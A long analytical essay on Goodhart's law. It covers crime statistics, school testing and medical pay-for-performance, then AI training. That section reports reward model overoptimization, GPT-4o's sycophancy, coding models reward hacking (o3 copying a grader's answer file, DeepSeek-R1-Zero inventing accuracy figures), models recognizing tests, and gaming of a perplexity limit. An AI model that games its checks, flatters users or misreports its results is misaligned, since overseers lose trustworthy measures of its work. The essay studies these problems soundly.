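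The best-known failure, in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for killing them, may never have happened. In 1872 the government of Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake killed, according to Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, which draws on newspapers and official records of the time. Monthly claims rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 a year later, and the government then halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that there was enough wild land to catch any number of them. In 1877 officials in Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later, naturalists told them that breeding was "highly improbable". The naturalists thought the rumour came from people who found snake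 eggs and kept them until they hatched.

The society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, but it is a snake-rescue group that wants people to stop using the phrase "cobra effect", and missing records can't prove that nobody bred snakes. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) also finds little historical evidence for the usual version of the story, which is set in Delhi.

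Selection bias is less of a problem for comparisons within a single case. New York's homicide count stayed more reliable than its larceny count under the same commanders, and that difference doesn't depend on why researchers chose to study New York.

### How hard people pushed

The second objection is that the successful measures faced only weak pressure. Pressure has at least four parts: what people stood to gain or lose, how freely they could choose their methods, how skilled they were, and how long they had. These ratings are rough judgements:

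| Measure | Stakes | Freedom | Skill | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | Low: prestige and aid | Wide | Moderate | 15 years | Tracked |
| Airline accident rate | Low for the published rate | Narrow: strict safety rules | High | Decades | Tracked |
| Homicide | High: commanders' careers | Wide | Moderate | Decades | Tracked |
| Other recorded crime | High: commanders' careers | Wide | Moderate | Decades | Real fall, exaggerated |
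| Reported vaccination | Moderate: $20 a child | Wide | Low | Under ten years | About half the gain was real |
| Four-hour waits | High: jobs and fines | Wide | Moderate | Two decades | Real gain, with gaming |
| Ontario checklists | Low: publication | Wide | Low | A few years | Probably drifted |
| Laboratory emissions | High: no pass, no sale | Wide: hidden software | Very high | Decades | Drifted |

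No common unit exists for adding these up or comparing them across cases, although researchers who train AI systems can measure part of the pressure they apply. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) classified many features of school incentive schemes but did not rate their consequences as large or small. The panel said it "lacked an objective way of making such a determination".

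The objection applies well to child mortality and airline accidents, but less well to homicide. The measures that failed also didn't always face more pressure than those that succeeded. Theft counts were under the same pressure as homicide counts, and Ontario's hospitals had little at stake beyond a published percentage. In both cases, the ease of cheating seems to explain the failure better than pressure does.

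A more serious gap in the evidence is that none of the three measures that kept tracking welfare faced experts working full time to improve the number by any means available. The laboratory emissions test did, and Volkswagen's engineers defeated it for years. We don't know whether a homicide count would stay accurate against people that skilled.

In the late 1980s, John Cannell's reports suggested that American educators were deliberately manipulating standardized tests to produce false gains. Later researchers cited the reports as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) questions that interpretation because it leaves out cheating and lax security.

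### Tests that count and tests that don't

School testing provides evidence that nobody selected because of how it turned out. American states judge schools by their own tests. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, covers the same subjects and grades, but it tests only a sample of pupils and has no direct consequences for their schools. Coaching for the state test should therefore raise NAEP scores less than state scores.

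*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores between 2009 and 2024 with the NAEP changes for the same state, subject and grade. It covered all 50 states and Washington, D.C., but excluded the pandemic period from 2019 to 2022 and cases where a state had changed its test or lacked usable data. On average, state scores rose by 0.046 standard deviations every two years while NAEP scores fell by 0.005, a gap of about 0.05.

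This looks like mild Goodhart drift, because the scores that counted kept rising while the others stalled. But state tests follow the state's own curriculum, so pupils may have learned things that NAEP doesn't cover, and reardon and colleagues leave the cause open. They estimate the correlation between the two sets of changes at 0.74 to 0.83, so states that improved more on their own tests usually improved more on NAEP too. (That estimate allows for error in linking one year's state test to the next. Without the allowance, the correlation is 0.45.)

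No Child Left Behind, a federal law of 2001, required every pupil to be proficient by 2014, and by the late 2000s about a third of schools were missing their yearly targets. Its replacement in 2015 confined most sanctions to the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of schools, according to *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (2026), a review chapter. If pressure were the main cause of the gap between the tests, the gap should have shrunk a good deal after that. It was 0.068 in 2009–2011, 0.009 in 2011–2013, 0.055 in 2017–2019 and 0.049 in 2022–2024. There is no clear pattern, though frequent changes of test make this a rough comparison. An earlier study of 26 states had found a gap of 0.08 for 2003–2005.

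To judge whether attaching consequences to tests raised learning, the National Research Council relied partly on a synthesis of 14 studies comparing states with and without such policies before 2001. Of 76 estimated effects, 66 were positive, 2 were zero and 8 were negative. The average was 0.08 standard deviations, measured mostly on NAEP. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, equates this to moving a pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. High school exit exams had an average effect of zero.

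Chicago began penalizing both schools and pupils for low scores in 1996. Mathematics scores, averaged over three grades, then rose by 0.11 standard deviations on the test used for the penalties but by only 0.04 on a test with no penalties attached, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not appear on the second test. The 0.04 figure is also unreliable, because it averages a clear rise in one grade with a clear fall in another. A separate study used unusual patterns in pupils' scores to identify about 5 per cent of Chicago's teachers as likely cheats.

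*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* takes a more favourable view than the National Research Council, partly because newer studies found larger effects and partly because it doesn't regard 0.2 standard deviations as small. It also describes a Texas study that followed pupils into adulthood. In schools at risk of a "low performing" label, test scores rose, and pupils were more likely to finish college and earned more at 25. In higher-performing schools the effect was negative, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from the test. The same policy led to higher scores and real benefits in some schools and harmed pupils in others, depending on how the school responded.

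### Paying family doctors for quality

In 2004 Britain began paying family doctors according to more than 150 indicators of good care, such as whether they had checked a diabetic patient's feet. The scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework, at first supplied 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of it and could calculate effects from 11. They compared each indicator with where its earlier trend was heading:

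| Indicators | Median change after one year, in points | Median change after three years, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced | +6.1 (83 indicators) | +0.7 (72 indicators) |
| Never paid for | 0.0 (19 indicators) | −1.9 (19 indicators) |
| Payment withdrawn | −10.7 (31 indicators) | −12.8 (31 indicators) |

After one year, 74 of 83 indicators were above trend, but after three years only 40 of 72 were. Some indicators had little room left to improve. The small decline in unpaid care suggests effort substitution, though all 19 indicators of unpaid care come from a single study.

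The evidence from withdrawing payments is stronger, because recorded quality had been steady beforehand and some practices kept the payments. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared 979 practices in Scotland, which dropped the scheme in 2016, with 7,921 in England, which kept it. England had stopped paying for some indicators in 2014. Minchin, Roland and colleagues, in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, tracked 12 of those indicators in 2,819 practices, and recorded quality fell on all 12 within a year.

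These falls may overstate how much care the payments had been producing, because a doctor who stops being paid to record advice about exercise may still give it. According to the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, the researchers thought that the smaller falls, such as those in blood-pressure management, reflected real changes in care. They were more cautious about the largest falls, which were in records of advice and of whether epilepsy patients were free of seizures.

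There was also some gaming. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood-pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower, and closer to the target, than readings taken at other times of the year.

Hospital admissions and deaths measure patients' health more directly than a doctor's notes do. By the third year, emergency and other admissions that good care from a family doctor can prevent had fallen by about 8 per cent relative to other admissions, although other programmes were also aimed at reducing them. Deaths from the conditions the scheme covered did not fall faster than expected from the record of comparable countries. Patients may have benefited, but much less than the first year's scores suggested.

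### Where nobody looked for drift

None of this shows what share of targeted measures fail. Reviews of gaming can't show it either, because they collect studies of things going wrong. Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, name gaming among the most prominent side effects. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, classified such effects using 41 papers, and most research on the subject came from England or the United States. These reviews help explain how targets fail, but a target that caused no trouble would rarely prompt a paper on its unintended consequences.

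Reviews of payment schemes are better because they start from the scheme instead of the failure, but they often lack data on unintended consequences. *Systematic review*, a 2010 survey of pay for performance, noted that earlier reviews had little evidence on how often these consequences occur. *Reports of unintended consequences of financial incentives to improve management of hypertension* found only eight studies since 2006 that had tested for them. *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care*, a later overview of existing reviews, found mixed results. Some reviews reported that doctors avoided risky patients or neglected unrewarded care, while others found no evidence that doctors avoided risky patients.

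"No drift found" is a result only if the study looked for drift with a method that could have detected it. A randomized trial of payments for treating high blood pressure checked whether doctors had pushed patients' blood pressure too low, and found that they hadn't. Kelman and Friedman's study of English hospital waits also looked for drift. But if a study of family doctors measures only the records that earn the payment, it hasn't tested for drift, and a count of successes should leave that indicator out.

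### A study that could settle the question

An estimate of how often targeted measures fail would need a list made before anyone knew the results:

1. Researchers register every numerical target that a chosen group of governments sets over, say, two years.
2. For each target, they name an independent measure of the goal, decide who will collect it, and state how large a divergence will count as drift. If no such measure exists, they record that too.
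3. They rate the stakes, freedom, skill and time, and separately how easy it would be to falsify the number. This would help to show whether failures come from pressure or from easy cheating.
4. They follow every target for at least ten years, including those that governments quietly drop. A one-year study of Britain's family doctors would have reported a success that had mostly gone by the third year.

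A list of 100 targets would be enough to estimate roughly what share of targets keep tracking real welfare. If half of those on the list did, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. Comparing the effects of stakes and ease of cheating would take a longer list.

The list alone couldn't show that a target caused the changes that followed it. In *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, one of the researchers behind the English study suggests choosing at random which practices receive payments when a scheme begins, or which lose them when it ends. Governments could randomly assign many local targets in the same way. The independent measures would also have to stay free of rewards and penalties throughout, since a state that began paying schools for their NAEP scores would give them a reason to coach pupils for NAEP as well.

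## What happens to proxies when AI systems are trained on them

The developers of an AI system can record how much pressure they put on a proxy, whereas no police force or hospital kept a record of how hard it worked to improve its figures. Developers know how many answers the system tried and how far training has changed it. In an experiment they can also measure the goal at every stage, so they can see how well the proxy tracks the goal as the pressure rises.

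### Training against a reward model

The developers of a chatbot want it to give good answers, but people are far too slow to judge the millions of answers it produces in training. The usual solution is a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts human judgements and whose score serves as the proxy:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers in pairs and choose the better one.
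3. Developers train the reward model to predict these choices. It can then score any answer, including ones that nobody has read.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
5. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Repeating steps 4 and 5 many times is called *reinforcement learning*. A simpler method, *best-of-n*, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

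### A goal that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what each method does to the goal. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced them with those of a large reward model, which they called the *gold* model. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of those judgements to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

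They measured the pressure as a distance, d, from the starting model. This distance is the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, here the distributions of the chatbot's answers before and after optimization. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only about 3.2.

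With the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how soon further optimization starts to undo the improvement. The first formula expands to αd − βd², and its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β). Up to that point the proxy tracks the goal, but beyond it the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is Goodhart drift. The second curve also rises and then falls, peaking where log d = α/β − 1.

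Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score under best-of-n then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. If the formula held that far, all the improvement would be gone when d is 5.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. If β in the example falls to 0.1 and α stays the same, the peak moves to d = 5 and doubles in height. Reaching that peak by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt, so in practice choosing from more answers would always help.

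More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The researchers tried only two sizes of chatbot, and the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But d can't be used to compare pressure between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score before the decline began.

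Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline in the gold score, because it would only have slowed the score's rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. In other experiments, they had seen chatbots write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

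A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the one in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, had the same effect as stopping early: it prevented some of the decline but did not raise the peak. Retraining the reward model on fresh judgements should do more. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain before each one, the reinforcement learning formula implies that the final gold score rises by βd log k. Four rounds would add twice as much as two, and 16 rounds would add only four times as much as two. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, and the researchers did not test it.

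The experiment relies on a gold model, so it can't measure mistakes that human judges make. The paper mentions one such case, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to *appear* to grasp a ball. The chatbots were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the researchers warned that their formulas might not hold for AI systems that could.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

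On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release was completed.

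OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company thought an update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

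Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the model had just been trained on. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

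People caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious. A smaller shift towards agreement might have produced equally good ratings without drawing complaints. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model on its testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good.

### Rewards that come from tests

Developers train coding models mostly on rewards that need no human judgement. The model gets faulty software, tries to repair it, and earns the reward if the repaired version passes a set of tests. A passing test is more objective than a thumbs-up, but it still allows *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well by means its designers did not want.

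*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models jobs such as searching logs and analyzing data, and left in the kinds of shortcuts common in ordinary test set-ups. In one job, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log file for certain records. Instead, it found a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small statistical model. It worked out that the checking program looked only for three accuracy figures and a model file, so it made up plausible figures and submitted an empty file.

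Thaman also made harder versions of the jobs, with more data or tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The rates below are the shares of runs in which a model took a shortcut:

| Model | Standard jobs | Harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model. V3's developers finished its training mainly with examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts more often, which suggests that training on rewards teaches a model to look for them, although the two models also differed in other ways. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder tasks, but the increases for the models that took the fewest are too small to be reliable individually.

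*SpecBench* (2026) reports far higher rates of reward hacking, at roughly 70 to 84 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, which involved making small, calculation-heavy programs run faster. Claude Opus 4.5, which took no shortcuts in Thaman's standard jobs, had the highest rate on these tasks, at 84 per cent. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate, 70.5 per cent, but the largest average gap between its apparent and real scores, so how often a model cheats is a poor guide to how much the cheating distorts its score. The gap also widened as models got more steps to work with, but the programs may still have improved, with the real score rising more slowly than the apparent one.

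Because the same model had rates of 0 and 84 per cent, no single figure can describe how often AI systems cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on AI testing, draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from such rates, partly because researchers use "reward hacking" to mean several different things. The rates also don't always rise as models improve. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, especially when the problem was ambiguous, but the rate had fallen over time among Anthropic's reasoning models.

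### What reduced reward hacking

Thaman repeated the jobs after closing the shortcuts. The models could no longer read files meant for the grading program or change the parts of the system that measured their work, and the grader checked each step. The average rate of reward hacking fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. Thaman measured success by recalculating the right answers where the models couldn't reach them, and the success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The models could therefore have done most of this work honestly, and had cheated because it was easier.

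Asking a model to criticize its own work was less dependable. In *SpecBench*, one version cut the rate from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but two close variants did not reduce it. Reading the model's written reasoning catches many cases, but not all. Models that showed their reasoning explained the shortcut in 72 per cent of the episodes that Thaman found, usually describing it as a sensible way to save time.

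Removing shortcuts doesn't necessarily stop a model from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent models 20 hard programming tasks in an environment with every trace of the answers removed. Nearly every model still searched for an answer at some point instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. The searches couldn't succeed, so the score remained a fair measure of the models' own work, but the same models might find answers in a less careful set-up. Gui argues that they learned the habit in training environments that did contain the answers. That is plausible, but the study tested models that were already trained and did not vary their training. Gui also chose the tasks for their difficulty, so the result can't show how common such searches are in everyday programming.

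### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof written for a computer leaves much less room for reward hacking. The author states the theorem in a formal language and writes out every step, and the score is whether a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. An argument that only looks convincing will fail at the first step that doesn't follow. A proof also has to cover every case, whereas a faulty program can pass a set of tests by handling the limited number of inputs they try.

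Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as Linford reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians proved it in the 1990s, but experts need months to check a proof of that length by hand. If the checker works, nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof or understand how the system found it.

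The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what people intended. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's theorem makes a typing error and assumes that n is both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof a few lines long. An AI system searching for any acceptable proof would probably find it. Fermat's theorem is short enough for a mathematician to check the statement by eye. Checking is harder when a theorem depends on pages of new definitions, and the risk of a wrong statement is greater if the system rewarded for the proof also writes the statement.

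The proxy remains reliable here because the checker tests everything the score is supposed to measure, so extra optimization has almost nothing else to exploit. Very few goals can be checked this completely. Even in mathematics, people also want proofs that explain why something is true, and a checker does not test for that.

### Benchmarks and real work

AI companies also compete on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A high score attracts customers and investors, so benchmarks are targets even when nobody trains a model on them directly.

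Selection alone can inflate a score. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would average 70 on a benchmark if tested many times, and a single test is typically off by 2 points. If the company tests each version once and publishes only the best result, it will report about 73 on average, while a rival with one equally good model will report about 70. This is regressional Goodhart, and testing the chosen version again on new questions would remove the 3 extra points.

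A larger problem is that benchmarks may not resemble the work people want done. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch also gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models tested met the standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

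The previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 166 and 164 on the index, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that both averaged 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks in October. Anthropic's next version therefore improved on both measures, while OpenAI's improved only on the index. That looks like Goodhart drift in OpenAI's model. The evidence is thin because Epoch grades only a few kinds of task, and small changes in the tasks or the grading could account for part of the difference.

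A model can also do worse at real work than its benchmark scores suggest, even when nobody has gamed the benchmark. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why scores and usefulness differ. Developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark, benchmarks tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade, and their designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones instead of comparing models with people. Only the first comes from treating the score as a target. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A question with a single right answer would rarely reveal that kind of mistake.

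The ranking also depends on which work the tasks represent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it found the model weak at software engineering. Epoch's 17-point gap is therefore good evidence about the kind of work Epoch tested, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is more useful in general.

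Over a longer period, AI systems' performance on real work has improved along with their benchmark scores. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. When the index began, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. Some of that gain came from better software around the model, which helps it to use tools and work through a long project. The rate has risen about sixfold, so the rising benchmark scores did reflect real improvement at this work, even though most of them would suggest a far higher rate.

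## Whether AI-optimized measures share the conditions that protected the older ones

Christiano's forecast concerns AI systems that work to improve figures about people, such as hospital waits, recorded crime or the time users spend on a website, whereas benchmark scores measure an AI system's own abilities. Six conditions helped older figures about people keep tracking welfare, and several of those conditions depend on who does the optimizing.

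### Counting the outcome itself

A government that used AI to reduce child deaths would still have to keep children alive to bring the true number down. AI therefore doesn't weaken this protection where a measure already counts the outcome, but it may make such measures less common. Machine learning needs many quick results to learn from, and Thomas and Uminsky point out that short-term quantities are much easier to measure than long-term ones. In 2012, for example, Google treated more time spent on YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, said this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who believed that other media were lying kept watching YouTube.

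Researchers can test a measure like this by asking users about the posts an algorithm picks for them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers then used Twitter's data service to get the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users answered questions about both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. Comparing the sets helped the researchers tell whether the algorithm was promoting angry tweets or users had simply chosen to follow accounts that posted them.

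| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |

Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Earlier randomized experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking increased time spent on the site, so it raised the proxy without giving people more of the political content they said they wanted.

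The study compares two sets of tweets at one moment, so it can't test for Goodhart drift, which would require the gap to have grown as Twitter optimized harder. Its finding about preferences also concerns political tweets, and users may still value the ranking for other things. Stated preferences don't fully capture welfare either. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what users said they valued, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more tweets that agreed with their existing views.

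Engagement was a poorly protected measure to begin with. It counts behaviour instead of benefit, and the company that profits from it also records it. Its failure is a reason to worry about similar measures, but it doesn't show that AI would make a well-protected measure stop tracking welfare.

A different problem with health-care algorithms is that a proxy can be wrong before anyone optimizes it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model that predicted strokes from medical records. Some of its best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, which make no sense as causes of a stroke. The model mostly identified people who use a lot of health care, because the data included a stroke only if the patient had reached a doctor, received the right tests and been billed.

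In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a related fault in an algorithm that American hospitals were using to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which the hospitals used as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers then found that predicting a mixture of illness and cost removed 84 per cent of the bias.

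This algorithm predicted cost, as its designers intended, and did not exploit a loophole. The designers' mistake was to use cost as a measure of how sick people were, and the algorithm repeated that mistake for every patient it scored. The researchers could find it because the hospital's records also contained diagnoses and test results, which measured sickness separately.

### Evidence that someone else holds

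AI doesn't make a body or a crashed aircraft easier to hide, but many other measures depend on written records, which AI systems can produce. Suppose a police department uses one AI system to write crime reports and judges it by the crime rate. The system would be in the same position as a New York precinct under CompStat, but it could slightly understate crimes in thousands of reports without persuading any officers to help. There would also be fewer witnesses, and much of the evidence of gaming in New York and Pakistan came from people who had seen it or taken part in it.

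Software keeps logs, which can be better evidence than an officer's memory. Nobody routinely read the logs of Washington's police computers, but an AI system could read all of them.

A system that deals with people directly can also influence their survey answers. In the Twitter study, a handful of tweets changed what readers said about their political opponents. Similar influence could change how safe people say they feel, or how satisfied they say they are with their lives, without anyone falsifying an answer. It is much less likely to make a mother fail to mention a child who died. Counts of events should therefore remain more reliable than reports of feelings under AI optimization. Several of Christiano's examples, including life satisfaction and people's sense of safety, are reports of feelings.

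### A checker with no stake in the result

The Gujarat experiment showed that pollution auditors report more honestly when the factory doesn't choose or pay them. AI could make independent audits much cheaper. In Washington, for example, it could compare every emergency call with the crime report that followed and pass the doubtful cases to a person for review. That review would partly answer the police's objection that callers' first descriptions are often wrong.

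An automatic checker can also be easy to game. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading software, used in at least 22 American states, that relied mainly on features such as vocabulary, spelling and sentence length. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well. Current language models would recognize gibberish, but they can have subtler blind spots. A checker trained on the same human judgements as the system it checks may share those blind spots, which was a weakness of OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update.

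An AI auditor therefore has to make different mistakes from the system it audits, as well as having nothing to gain from the score. The Gujarat experiment didn't have to test for that first kind of independence. People could check for it by repeating a random sample of the AI's audits themselves, as technicians did in Gujarat.

### Predictable tests and cheap cheating

Volkswagen's engineers had to write rules that recognized an emissions test, but AI models can sometimes recognize a test without anyone programming them to. This ability makes occasional, announced tests less trustworthy. Continuous measurement should still work, as it did with American air monitors, and cheaper sensors would let governments use it in more places.

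It is harder to say whether AI makes cheating easier relative to honest work, because it can make honest work easier too. A hospital could use AI to find free beds sooner or to discover which admissions stop the waiting-time clock. Discovering the loophole may be easier, and a system that can try far more strategies than a manager is more likely to find it. In the coding experiments, closing the known shortcuts nearly ended the cheating and hardly reduced the models' success. That is encouraging for tasks whose answers a program can recalculate, but a hospital's performance can't be checked that way.

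Outsiders also start to game a measure once an algorithm acts on it. Marketplaces sell fake reviews and fake followers to people who want to rank higher in search results or recommendations.

### How quickly people can repair a measure

Household surveys of child deaths are years apart, while a company can change a ranking algorithm within days, so a gap between the measure and real welfare could grow for a long time before the next survey. Testers of AI have a similar difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. But slower checks can still be fast enough. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that capability can grow faster than control while existing safeguards still have an adequate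 margin.

AI could help people to analyze surveys and revise measures faster, provided that someone still pays for the surveys after the recent cuts.

### The dispute over perplexity

A dispute in late 2026 shows people looking for faults in a measure before relying on it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress in AI (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). AI companies would agree not to go beyond a given level until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then backed the idea in a post. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

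Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability p to the piece of text that actually comes next. The *loss* is the average of −ln p over a long text, and perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, so a company near the limit would gain by making its model look worse.

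Raising a model's perplexity without making it much less useful could be easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that can never produce the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version also works. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 4 starts giving one piece of text in a hundred a probability of one in a million instead of one quarter. Its perplexity rises to about 4.5, but if the affected pieces are unimportant, it remains almost as useful.

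Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that companies could game it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a company could change its training, at almost no cost, to worsen the loss without weakening the model.

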